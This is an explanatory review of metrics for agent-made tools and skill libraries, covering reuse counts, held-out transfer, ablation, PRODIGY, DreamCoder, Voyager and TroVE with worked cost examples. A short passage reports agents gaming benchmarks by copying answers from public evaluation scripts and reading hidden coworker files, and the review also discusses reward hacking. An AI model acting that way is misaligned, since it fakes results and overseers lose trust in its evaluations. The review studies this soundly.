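# Measuring the value of agent-made tools by reuse and by transfer to held-out tasks

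## Why a tool's value shows only after the task that produced it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Many agents write code, which usually disappears when the task ends, but some can save it and load it in the next task. An agent-made tool is executable code that an agent wrote and stored for later use. A skill is any stored procedure, in text, code or both, such as a checklist for reconciling two spreadsheets. An agent's library is the set of tools and skills it can use. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use these terms differently in *SoK*, a survey of the field. They reserve "tool" for a single fixed operation, such as a web search, and class a reusable script as a skill.

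A script can run perfectly and never be useful again, so checking that a tool works reveals little about its value. Researchers therefore measure how often the agent reuses the tool on later tasks and whether having it improves the agent's performance on them.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two language models a command line and a folder that persisted from one office task to the next, with a prompt that encouraged them to leave reusable scripts there. The 480 tasks came from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the agents had to work from shared files. The most widely used tool was a script named `extract_text.py`, which pulls text out of documents and ran in 254 of the 960 pairs of a task and a model. The agents wrote the script in at most a couple of those pairs and reused it in the rest.

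### The cost comes first

In an early study of the economics of tool reuse, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then a strong and expensive model, three solved examples of one kind of problem, such as finding a meeting time that suits everybody. GPT-4 wrote a Python function to solve such problems, tested it on three more examples, and packaged it with instructions for turning a question into a function call. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the package to answer 240 new questions. On meeting scheduling, it got all of them right, compared with 18.9% without the function. GPT-4 produced a valid scheduling function in only three of five attempts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none.

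In their account, the cost of answering *n* questions with the tool grows as *nc* + *C*, where *c* is the price of a call to the cheap model and *C* is the price of a call to the expensive one, GPT-4, which is more than 15 times as high. Suppose that making the function takes ten GPT-4 calls at exactly 15 times the price of a cheap call. If a cheap call costs one unit, making the tool and using it for a single question costs 151 units, while asking GPT-4 directly costs 15. The two costs are equal at about 11 questions. For 240 questions, the tool costs 390 units and GPT-4 costs 3,600.

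Cai and colleagues knew that 240 questions of the same kind would follow. An agent in the middle of a task usually doesn't know what comes next, and its score for that task doesn't depend on later tasks. Suppose the task requires some figures from an awkwardly formatted log file. The agent can read the file and copy the figures out, or it can write a general parser, test it on odd cases, document it and save it. Both approaches earn the same score. If the score also includes a penalty for tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that vendors charge for), the agent that wrote the parser scores lower.

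Some tools show their value during the task that produced them. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent had to find one year's medical records among the files on a desktop. It wrote a script that combined all the images into one so it could read them at once. The script saved more work within that task than it took to write, so a score for the current task would favour it. Such a score would not reward extra work that helps only later tasks, such as handling file formats absent from the current task.

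The problem is worst when the score is also used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt tasks many times, give each attempt a numerical reward, and adjust the model to make behavior that earned a high reward more likely. The model may also learn to raise its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure, which researchers call gaming or reward hacking.

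If the reward covers only the current task, careful tool making adds nothing to it, and a token penalty will train the agent to stop doing it. This is a case of the temporal credit-assignment problem, which *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) defines as identifying which actions contributed to a delayed outcome. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, observe that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each task separately, although a skill's quality often becomes clear only after several tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, identify "indirect and delayed" feedback as the main difficulty in training a model to manage a skill collection. Both groups train on sequences of related tasks, so that what the agent stores early can affect later rewards.

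### Four measures of later use

The simplest measure is the reuse count, which is how many times, or in how many later tasks, an agent uses a stored tool. It doesn't show whether the tool helped, and it depends heavily on the counting rule. Mak and colleagues count a call as reuse across tasks only if the agent created the tool in an earlier task, and they exclude calls that write or update the file. *CUAWright* uses a looser rule, counting an executable file as reused if it appears in at least two separate execution commands. By that rule, 192 of the 776 executable files its agent created (24.7%) were reused. A script that ran twice in one task and never again would count as reused in *CUAWright* but not under Mak and colleagues' rule.

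A second approach tests the tool on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in making, editing or selecting it. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, define the gain of a skill *s* in percentage points (pp) as

$$G_{\text{test}}(s) = 100\,[\,a_{\text{test}}(s) - a_{\text{test}}(\varnothing)\,],$$

where $a_{\text{test}}(s)$ is the success rate on the held-out tasks with the skill and $a_{\text{test}}(\varnothing)$ the rate with no skill at all. This captures transfer, the change in results on other tasks that a tool from earlier ones brings about. The change can be much smaller than results on the original tasks suggest: of 21 skills that improved on their training tasks, only five kept the whole improvement. What the number can't show is how often tasks of that kind turn up in real work, because the researcher chose the test set.

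In a library ablation, the researcher runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the library, or part of it, and compares the results. The total effect is the mean result with the library available minus the mean without it, over all tasks, including those where the agent ignored the library. Ablation comes closest to measuring what the library adds, but removing the whole library at once doesn't show which tools mattered, and the measured effect can change if the agent gets as much computation without the library as with it.

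The two arms also have to run side by side, because the score without the tool can change between evaluations. In *VISE* (2026), the skill method CoEvoSkills scored 52.44 in one evaluation on SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, and 46.44 in another. Its gain over the run without skills in the same evaluation barely changed, from 10.24 points to 9.96. By subtraction, the agent without skills dropped from 42.20 to 36.48, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in CoEvoSkills' score.

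The last set-up is the task stream, a sequence of tasks that the agent solves in order while its library persists. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) have agents write skills after each task or part of a task and retrieve stored skills before the next, and compare them with the same agents without skills. A stream tests the whole cycle, including the effect of bad skills that the agent stores and later uses. However, it makes the value of an individual tool hard to isolate. Feng and colleagues criticize end-to-end scores for hiding what each skill contributed, even in studies that also publish reuse counts. Task order could matter too, so they reran part of their experiment with the tasks reshuffled to check that their conclusions held.

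### One script under all four

Suppose the agent with the log file does write its parser, using 20,000 tokens, and then works on fifty more tasks. Eight of them involve the same kind of file, and the parser saves 4,000 tokens on each. The agent's success rate stays the same because it could already extract the figures by hand, slowly. The gross saving is 32,000 tokens and the net saving is 12,000.

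The reuse count is 8, or 8 tasks in 50. It would also be 8 if the script had wasted 4,000 tokens each time.

On held-out tasks the gain in success is 0 pp, and whether a token saving appears depends on which tasks are sampled. If 16% of tasks involve such files, a researcher who samples ten new tasks has about a 17% chance (0.84^10) of getting none where the script helps, and would then conclude that it does nothing.

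Ablation on the 50 later tasks also gives a total effect of zero on success and a saving of 32,000 tokens. The saving averages 640 tokens per task, or 4,000 across only the eight tasks that used the script. Neither average includes the 20,000 tokens the agent used to write the script before the 50 tasks began. Including them reduces the saving to 240 tokens per task. If the agent must also read a 240-token description of the script at the start of every task, the net saving is zero.

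The stream includes the first task, so its total is the net saving of 12,000 tokens, again with no change in success. The agent has used 20,000 extra tokens after the first task and breaks even at the fifth reuse. That is the fifth later task if the eight log-file tasks come first, but the forty-seventh if they come last, so a study that stopped after forty could have recorded only a loss.

All of this depends on the number eight, which comes from the tasks that arrived. The script could be the same in every row below.

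| Later tasks that use the parser (of 50) | Tokens saved on those tasks | Net, after 20,000 tokens for writing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20,000 |
| 3 | 12,000 | −8,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 8 | 32,000 | +12,000 |
| 20 | 80,000 | +60,000 |

A survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), calls this "an amortized trade-off": making a skill may not be worthwhile for one task but may be well worthwhile across many. Published figures vary considerably. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), making a skill took a median of 363,600 tokens and each reuse saved about 139,000, so the skill broke even after roughly three reuses. The baseline was the same agent with human-written skills, so the figure is hard to interpret as a saving over having no skill.

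In other cases, reuse saves nothing. Building a skill in *SkillGen* (2026) took between 2.2 million and 10.2 million tokens depending on the benchmark, and calls with the skill were then longer than calls without it. On ScienceWorld, one of the benchmarks, the average call went from 1,630 tokens to 1,977. At that rate, each reuse adds to the total tokens used, so the skill is worth building only if it improves the answers. For a set of 12 tasks, *EvoClawBench* (2026) lists the break-even reuse count as "never" for both tokens and dollars.

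### Describing a library and rewarding its maker

People use these scores for two purposes, and a measure that suits one can be poor for the other. The first is diagnosis, where an analyst wants to know what a finished library is worth. The analyst can rerun everything without the library, compare this ablation with the reuse count, and investigate anything odd. This gives a fair picture of the log parser. The agent used it eight times, and it prevented no failures but saved a modest number of tokens. The analysis doesn't change how the agent behaves.

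The second purpose is to reward an agent for building the library, which makes the score a training signal. The score must be a single number, credited to the particular decision that earned it, and computed during training for a very large number of attempts. Repeating each attempt without the library may take too much compute. The log parser shows how much the choice of number matters. A reward equal to the gain in success is zero, the same as for writing no script. A reward equal to the reuse count is 8 whether the script saves tokens or wastes them. Net tokens capture that difference, but the same decision to write the same script then earns 12,000 in one stream and loses 8,000 in another, and only an average over many streams would show whether the decision was good.

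Success on a single later task is also noisy. In *VISE*, the method Self-Refine earned full marks on 50 tasks in each of two evaluations, but nine of the 50 were different the second time. A reward that depends on whether the next task succeeds will include much of this noise.

Usage counts can also be gamed, though this is hardly a problem when they are used only for private diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues describe a case from ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills where download numbers affected a skill's ranking. The most downloaded skill had nine security vulnerabilities, two of them critical, and 4,000 faked downloads had helped its ranking. People rather than agents presumably faked these downloads, but a download count is a usage count, and the publisher had a reason to inflate it.

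Agents also find shortcuts. While Mak and colleagues were developing their office tests, agents with a command line took answers from the evaluation scripts in a benchmark's public code repository. Others read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers as intended. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the repository and encrypted the coworker files before the runs they report.

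## PRODIGY and DreamCoder: pricing a tool by how often it saves work

Researchers had to decide whether stored routines were worth keeping long before language models could write them. PRODIGY, a planning program from the 1980s, estimated how much time each learned rule saved. DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2020, measured how much shorter a routine made its programs.

### Rules that slowed a planner down

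PRODIGY took a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. At each step it had to choose which branch of the search to continue, which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A bad choice could lead it into a long dead end.

Steven Minton used a technique called explanation-based learning to let the planner learn from such mistakes. The learner picked an instructive choice, such as a failed one, from an earlier problem and used the description of the domain to prove why it had turned out that way. It then generalized the proof into a control rule, which made the planner select, reject or prefer certain options in similar situations. In a block-stacking problem, a rule might make the planner place the bottom block of a tower before the ones above it.

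The planner had to check the rules' conditions at every step to find which ones applied, and only those could save time. As the rules accumulated, the checks could take longer than the search they prevented, making the planner slower than it had been before learning anything. Researchers called this the utility problem.

Earlier work on explanation-based learning had generally treated a rule as useful if its conditions were simple to test. Minton argued that this couldn't guarantee a speed-up because it ignored the cost of running the rules. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, set a stricter condition: the total benefit of applying a rule has to exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, then had the system evaluate the costs and benefits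 of what it learned. His formula is

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of application}) - \text{average cost of checking}.$$

The average saving is the time the rule saves when it applies. The frequency is the share of checks in which it applies, and the planner spends time on every check.

Suppose a rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies and takes 4 milliseconds to check. If it applies in one check out of ten, its utility is 50 × 0.1 − 4, or 1 millisecond saved per check. If the mix of problems changes so that the same rule applies in only one check out of twenty, the planner loses 1.5 milliseconds per check.

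A rule that applies once in a hundred checks is worth keeping only if each use saves, on average, more than a hundred times the time a check takes. This threshold is the same whether the planner solves ten more problems or ten thousand.

### Estimating the saving

The saving is the hardest term to measure. The planner can time each check and count how often a rule applies, but it can't time a search that the rule prevented. PRODIGY estimated the saving from its training problems.

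*Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), an assessment of Minton's book on PRODIGY, describes the experiments. Minton generated random problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. In a learning phase, PRODIGY proposed rules from selected training problems and simplified their conditions to make them quicker to check. In a settling phase, it stopped learning new rules and used the existing ones on more problems, discarding any that took more time to check than they were estimated to save. Typically only about 20% of the rules survived. In a test phase, Minton ran PRODIGY on problems of gradually increasing complexity.

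With the surviving rules, PRODIGY ran two to three times as fast, close to its speed with handwritten rules. Simplifying and discarding rules were both critical to this result. In two of the three domains, PRODIGY also beat a rival method that stored whole sequences of actions as single steps.

Zito-Wolf had expected the benefit to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, because good control rules reduce the number of options at each step, but the data didn't clearly show this. He also pointed out that the three domains were very simple, which makes it hard to extrapolate from a factor of two or three.

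His other criticisms apply to almost any attempt to score tools one at a time. When several rules are active, the system may credit weak ones with some of the savings from good ones, and so rate rules wrongly. If two rules would both steer the planner away from the same dead end, the one that acts first may get all the credit. The result also depends on the training problems. Minton ordered his from easy to hard because the system learned better rules from simple problems, and Zito-Wolf noted that a learner won't always have such a convenient set.

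A later system, *COMPOSER*, kept PRODIGY's planner but tried to improve the estimates by gathering statistics and adding rules differently. It used hill climbing, changing the rule set in steps and keeping the changes that improved it, on a randomly drawn training set. Random sampling matters because how often a rule applies to hand-picked problems is a poor guide to how often it will apply later.

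In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) asked why explanation-based learning sped up problem solving in Minton's domains but not in others. He traced the success to nonrecursive explanations, which don't refer back to themselves. His theory also predicted that a static program transformer, which rewrites a domain's description instead of learning from solved problems, could match PRODIGY in some cases. In those cases, comparing PRODIGY with the unaided planner would overstate how much the planner gained from experience, since a one-off analysis would have produced the same speed-up.

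The formula also leaves out the quality of the answer. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes learned rules that supply a solution so readily that the problem solver misses a better one it would otherwise have found. Such a rule can have high utility by Minton's measure because it saves time, even though it makes the results worse.

### DreamCoder's score

DreamCoder writes small programs from examples. Given that "Alan Turing" should become "A.T.", it looks for a program that would also turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". It starts with a few basic operations, then repeatedly searches for programs that solve its training tasks, adds routines to its library, and trains a neural network to predict which routines a new task will need. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system, and a revised account published under the same title in 2021 includes some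 harder tests.

A routine enters the library if it makes everything shorter overall. "Everything" is the library itself plus the solutions to the training tasks, rewritten to use the library. For a library *D* and tasks *x*, the system minimizes

$$-\log P[D] \;+\; \sum_x \min_{\rho}\big(-\log P[x\mid\rho]\,P[\rho\mid D]\big),$$

where ρ ranges over equivalent rewritings of the solution already found for task *x*. The first term is the length of the library. In the 2021 version it is proportional to the total size of all the library's routines, multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. For ordinary input-output tasks, P[*x*|ρ] is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it doesn't, so among working programs only P[ρ|*D*] matters. That is the probability of producing the program by picking pieces from the library, and its negative logarithm acts as a length: programs made from a few commonly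 used pieces are short.

Counting symbols gives a simpler version of the same trade-off. Take a routine that is 12 symbols long, and suppose that calling it takes 3 symbols. If two solutions both need it, writing it out each time takes 24 symbols, while storing it once and calling it twice takes 12 + 6 = 18, a gain of 6. If only one solution needs it, storing it takes 15 symbols instead of 12, a loss of 3. In general, a routine of *s* symbols with a call of *c* symbols, used *n* times, gains

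$$n(s - c) - s.$$

A 4-symbol routine with the same 3-symbol call saves only one symbol per use. Its definition adds four symbols, so it produces a net saving from the fifth use.

| Uses | Gain from the 12-symbol routine | Gain from the 4-symbol routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | +6 | −2 |
| 4 | +24 | 0 |
| 5 | +33 | +1 |
| 10 | +78 | +6 |
| 82 | +726 | +78 |

The score therefore credits a trivial tool only when the symbols it saves outweigh those it adds to the library. A routine no longer than its own call never produces a gain, however often the system uses it. One that is only slightly longer eventually does, and the 4-symbol routine scores as much after 82 uses as the 12-symbol one does after ten. Raising λ only delays this gain. If each library symbol counts double, the long routine starts to gain at the third use and the short one at the ninth.

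This differs from Minton's formula, in which a rarely useful rule never becomes worth keeping because the planner spends time on every check. The symbol count includes a routine's definition only once, so the routine's value depends on its total number of uses, and a long enough run of tasks will justify almost any routine that recurs.

A use here means a place in a solution's text where the routine appears, so a call inside a loop that runs a thousand times counts once. Adding pointless calls would raise a reuse count, but it would also make the program longer and the score worse. The score depends on the final total length, so writing a long first draft and then shortening it gives no advantage. That protection would disappear if someone rewarded language-model agents for the number of symbols saved by compression, since they could write padded code first and shorten it afterwards.

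### What an unused routine costs

Unlike the symbol count, the full score penalizes each routine in the library for adding one more option whenever the system chooses the next piece of a program. Ellis and colleagues note that search difficulty is roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of likely routines at each choice.

Suppose the library has ten equally likely routines and a task needs a program of eight pieces. There are about 10^8, or 100 million, programs to consider. Adding a routine that shortens the solution to five pieces cuts this to 11^5, about 161,000. For another eight-piece task that the new routine doesn't help with, the number more than doubles, to 11^8, about 214 million.

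The same effect makes programs count as slightly longer in the score, because each piece is a little less probable when there are more to choose from. The 2021 version also adds a small penalty for each additional routine's weight, the number that sets how likely the system is to pick it. The neural network counteracts the growth in breadth by lowering the probability of routines the task is unlikely to need.

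The reduction in depth can be large. DreamCoder's solution for sorting a list takes five function calls using its learned library. The same program takes 32 calls when written in the basic operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

### Tests on held-out tasks

The score uses only the training tasks, so a good score could mean that the library merely fits them. Ellis and colleagues therefore measured success on held-out tasks. For list processing, drawing and tower building, they used half of the tasks for learning and the other half for testing. For text editing, they trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and tested on 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition.

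Ellis and colleagues found that DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the competition problems before learning and 79.6% after, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competition entry under the same limits.

The rise from 3.7% to 79.6% reflects the combined effect of the library and the neural network. Ellis and colleagues also reran the whole learning process without one or the other. In drawing and tower building, they report, neither reduced version ever solved more than 60% of the held-out tasks, while the full system solved nearly 100%. Removing either component therefore lowered the share of tasks solved in those two domains by about 40 percentage points or more. The two losses overlap, so they can't be added together as separate contributions.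 Much of the library's value depended on the network choosing well from it.

The version without library learning trained its network from the start to work with the basic operations alone, so it had a chance to adapt. That makes the loss more convincing than one measured by taking a finished library away from an agent that had learned to rely on it.

Ellis and colleagues also compared DreamCoder with simpler methods. One baseline searched for 24 hours per task, trying up to 400 million programs, whereas DreamCoder generally solved its tasks in under a minute, with a mean of 54 seconds. Two others stored every solution whole, without extracting the common parts. In every domain, DreamCoder solved at least as many held-out tasks as the best alternative. For the 2021 tests, they removed 31 list problems that a plain search could solve in ten minutes, which made it harder for a system to score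 well without a library.

*Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction* (Ellis, Morales and colleagues, 2018) tested an earlier version of DreamCoder with the same penalty on library size. The neural network barely helped on training tasks but let the system solve more held-out tasks before time ran out, so tests on training tasks alone would have missed some of its benefit.

Across domains, the depth of a library, meaning how many layers of routines call other routines, had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of tasks solved. The correlation with the number of routines was weaker. Both depth and success tend to grow as learning proceeds, so the correlation can't establish that depth was the cause. A set of 20 basic programming exercises gives a more direct comparison. The 2018 method built 14 routines and failed on the harder exercises, while DreamCoder built 11 that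 were more general and solved all 20. These were training tasks, but they show that how well a size penalty works depends on the candidate routines available.

### Which terms agent studies keep

Minton's formula is easy to apply to language-model agents. The log parser described earlier saves an average of 4,000 tokens per use and is used on 8 of 50 tasks, a frequency of 0.16. The agent also reads the parser's 240-token description at the start of every task, so the utility is 4,000 × 0.16 − 240 = 400 tokens per task. If only three of the 50 tasks involved log files, the utility would be zero, even without counting the tokens used to write the parser.

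Most agent studies measure only some of these terms. The reuse counts of Mak and colleagues and *CUAWright* measure only frequency. Piao and colleagues measure the gain on held-out tasks. That gain reflects the saving, as success instead of time, and any harm the skill does when the agent loads it, but not the frequency. *MUSE-Autoskill* measures the saving per reuse and the resources used to make the skill, but not how soon the reuses will happen.

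The total effect from a library ablation combines how much the tools save per use, how often they are used and the overhead of keeping them, so it can't show which of these caused a poor result. A library with zero total effect may contain good tools that the agent seldom needs, or tools it uses constantly to no benefit.

Neither older score counts the resources used to make a routine. Minton weighed a rule's benefits against the time spent testing it, and DreamCoder's score leaves out learning, which typically took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. This omission is reasonable when learning happens once, before the system goes into use, but less so for an agent that writes tools during its tasks. Cai and colleagues, *MUSE-Autoskill* and *SkillGen* all count the resources used to make a tool.

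Reuse counts hide the burden of keeping a tool more completely than any other part of its value. One agent might have ten scripts, and another the same ten plus 990 others. If both run those ten equally often, their reuse counts are identical, although the second agent has to search a much larger collection to find them.

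## Voyager and TroVE: removing the library, and what equal compute changed

Like DreamCoder, Voyager builds up a library of code as it solves problems, but a language model writes the code. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into better equipment. GPT-4 picked a task that suited the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a JavaScript program to do it. It revised the program using error messages and feedback from the game until GPT-4, prompted separately, judged the task complete or four rounds had passed. Voyager stored each successful program with a short description. For a new task, it retrieved the five stored programs that seemed most relevant and showed them to GPT-4, which could call them in its new code.

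### Voyager with and without its library

To test the library, Wang, Xie and colleagues removed it and left the rest of the system unchanged. They ran each version three times for up to 160 prompting iterations. In each iteration, GPT-4 writes or revises code. They recorded how many iterations each version took to reach each level of equipment.

| Equipment | Iterations with the library | Iterations without it |
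|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 |
| Iron | 21 ± 7 | 29 ± 11 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | not reached |

With three runs each, these differences are weak evidence of an effect. Even if the library made no difference, there would be a 50% chance that the only diamond success in six runs came from a run with the library.

Voyager also reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that took 92 iterations. Without its library, Voyager took 7, which is still 13 times as fast as AutoGPT, so the library contributed very little to that speed-up. The library seemed to matter more later on. The full version found 63 different items in 160 iterations, while the version without the library tended to plateau in the later stages, where new items depend on older ones.

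Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the agent on four tasks it hadn't seen, starting in a new world with an empty inventory. It had three attempts at each task and a limit of 50 iterations. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager, no library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3/3, 19 iterations | 2/3, 36 | 1/3, 39 | 0/3 |
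| Golden sword | 3/3, 18 | 3/3, 30 | 1/3, 30 | 0/3 |
| Lava bucket | 3/3, 21 | 3/3, 27 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Compass | 3/3, 18 | 3/3, 26 | 2/3, 30 | 0/3 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the library's benefit was almost entirely speed. It saved about 11 iterations per task on average. If building it took a full 160-iteration exploration run, the savings would offset that after about 15 such tasks. The new tasks included many steps Voyager had already done. For example, mining gold or diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which Voyager had made in each of its three exploration runs.

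The AutoGPT result is better evidence that the stored programs were useful in themselves, because AutoGPT had no part in writing them. It succeeded in four of 12 attempts with the library and in none without it. If the library made no difference, all four successes would occur in the attempts with the library about 5% of the time. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so its other parts, such as checking whether a task was complete, mattered more than the library.

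### How TroVE builds its toolbox

TroVE applies a similar idea to questions that a short Python program can answer. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TroVE*, gave a language model a stream of questions with no training examples and no correct answers to check against. For each question, the model writes 15 candidate programs, five in each of three modes:

- In import mode, it uses functions already in the toolbox.
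- In create mode, it writes a new helper function and uses it.
- In skip mode, it ignores the toolbox and uses only what Python provides.

TroVE discards programs that crash and picks the most common answer among the rest. If several programs give that answer, it keeps the program with the fewest operations. If that program came with a new function, TroVE adds the function to the toolbox.

Every 200 questions, TroVE deletes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀(*n*) uses, where *n* is the number of questions so far. The threshold is 1.15 after 200 questions and doesn't reach 2 until the 10,000th, so two uses are enough to keep a function through any subject in MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics problems. Because TroVE selects by reuse count, a helper whose body is no longer than a call to it survives with two uses, though DreamCoder's score would reject it.

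Wang, Neubig and Fried tested TroVE on 11 datasets, mostly with CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is weak by current standards. They ran each method five times and reported the best run. On the seven MATH subjects, they reported that TroVE improved accuracy by 30 to 120% over a baseline that used only skip mode. Accuracy rose from 15% to 25% in algebra and from 5% to 11% in intermediate algebra.

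The TroVE paper also tested a version that wrote a function for each question and never stored it. Weighted by the number of questions in each subject, accuracy was about 14% for the plain baseline, 19% for this version, and 22% for TroVE. So roughly two thirds of TroVE's gain over the baseline didn't require a library.

### Three reuses in 3,201 questions

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, reran TroVE on MATH and read the logs. They ignored stored import statements, such as a line that loads a standard mathematics package, because the model knows those anyway. That left 15 functions, all from three of the seven subjects. They counted a reuse only when a stored function appeared in a correct solution, and found three reuses in 3,201 questions. One was of a function that tests whether a number is a perfect square, and two were of a function that tests whether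 a number is prime.

They then turned off import mode, so the model could no longer see the library, and kept the number of attempts at 15, with eight in skip mode and seven in create mode. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two. In number theory it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library held only import statements.

The same study examined LEGO-Prover, which writes machine-checked proofs and stores lemmas, the intermediate results used in larger proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only 1,233 appeared in the prompts for the final proofs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tested a version with a separate library for each problem, so that nothing could carry over. It solved one problem fewer than the original, though the test covered only 12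 problems and two trials. A follow-up on LEGO-Prover, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), called for baselines with an equal computational budget.

### The plain baseline with 15 samples

TroVE's logs showed that reuse didn't cause the gain, but not what did. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the plain baseline the same model, majority vote and 15 samples per question as TroVE. They ran everything with five random seeds and reported averages instead of the best run.

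In the rerun, the plain baseline scored 24% with extra samples, and TroVE scored 22%. The baseline's original score is listed as 12%, but that matches a simple average of the seven subjects, while the 24% and 22% weight each subject by its number of questions. Weighted the same way, the original baseline score is about 14%, so the extra samples added about ten points rather than twelve. TroVE's original weighted score is also 22%. The table uses weighted totals throughout.

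| Subject (questions) | Plain, original | Plain, 15 samples | TroVE, original | TroVE, rerun | TroVE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (881) | 15% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| Counting and probability (291) | 14% | 24% | 26% | 24% | 27% |
| Geometry (237) | 6% | 8% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Intermediate algebra (503) | 5% | 14% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Number theory (497) | 16% | 28% | 25% | 27% | 30% |
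| Prealgebra (636) | 21% | 33% | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| Precalculus (156) | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 20% |
| All (3,201) | 14% | 24% | 22% | 22% | 25% |

In their tests, the plain baseline scored 14% with one sample per question, matching the original figure. They concluded that the original comparison had probably given the baseline one attempt per question and TroVE 15.

The last column reflects a correction in TroVE's favor. In the published description, all 15 programs vote together, but the code chose a winner within each mode and then held a vote among the three winners. If the right answer gets two of the five votes in each mode, and a wrong answer that differs from mode to mode gets the other three, the right answer leads overall by six votes to three, but the code eliminates it in every mode. With all 15 programs voting together, TroVE's accuracy rose from 22% to 25%, one point above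 the plain baseline, though that lead was not statistically significant.

TroVE's remaining lead is largest in precalculus, at five points, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that it learned no functions there, so learned functions can't explain the lead in that subject. The stored import statements may have helped, or the three different prompts may have produced a better mix of attempts. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that TroVE gave 5.5 distinct answers per question on average, compared with 4.8 for the plain baseline.

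More variety only helps if the vote picks the right answer. The correct answer was among the 15 candidates for 44% of questions with TroVE and 43% with the plain baseline, but accuracy after majority voting was about 19 points lower in both cases. Better selection could improve either method far more than the library improved TroVE.

The evidence is weaker outside MATH. Sesterhenn and colleagues ran the plain baseline on three sets of questions about tables, with one seed, and compared its scores with TroVE's original scores without rerunning TroVE.

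| Dataset | Plain, original | Plain, 1 sample | Plain, 15 samples | TroVE, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 43% | 36% | 46% | 47% |
| WTQ | 20% | 18% | 25% | 21% |
| HiTab | 9% | 8% | 15% | 18% |

With more samples, the plain baseline beat TroVE on WTQ and scored close to it on TabMWP, but TroVE kept a three-point lead on HiTab. The plain baseline's original score on TabMWP is well above the one-sample result, so the original baseline may have used several samples there.

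### Why a library arm gets extra attempts

A system that makes tools has to call the model more often, because it may write a function, test it, fix it, and then try the task again with and without it. The extra calls give the system more chances to get the task right, even if it never reuses a function.

Voting over several samples can raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers. The most common answer among 15 samples is then right more than 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In Sesterhenn and colleagues' tests, the plain baseline scored 14% with one sample, 18% with three, 23% with nine and 24% with 15.

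A budget-matched comparison lets the arm without the library spend as much as the arm with it. The difficulty is choosing what to count:

- **Samples.** This is the simplest unit for short questions, where each attempt is one call to the model. It ignores the length of the call, and import mode has to read the toolbox as well as the question. It also ignores time. With equal numbers of calls, TroVE took 148 hours on MATH and the plain baseline 84, probably because the plain calls ran in one batch.
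- **Steps.** An agent that acts on a website or a computer can have the same limit on actions in both arms. This leaves out the calls that write, check and retrieve skills, so the library arm still spends more.
- **Tokens.** A token count covers every call, including those that maintain the library. But nobody knows how many tokens an agent will use until it has finished, so researchers have to set a cap in advance or run the plain agent at several budgets and compare the curves.

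Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, argues that a cap also needs a rule for dividing the budget within each arm, because the treatment affects how much an agent uses. For TroVE, such a rule would have to specify how many of the 15 samples go to create mode.

### Whether to switch it on, and why it helps

Zhang considers comparing a system with a module on and off, without matching budgets, valid for deciding whether to use the module as specified, because the extra computation is part of what the user would be switching on. Someone who would otherwise take one answer from CodeLlama gains about eight points by using TroVE, which makes 15 calls instead of one. A budget-matched comparison is for someone who has already decided to make 15 calls and wants to know how to use them. That person gains about one point from TroVE, or possibly nothing.

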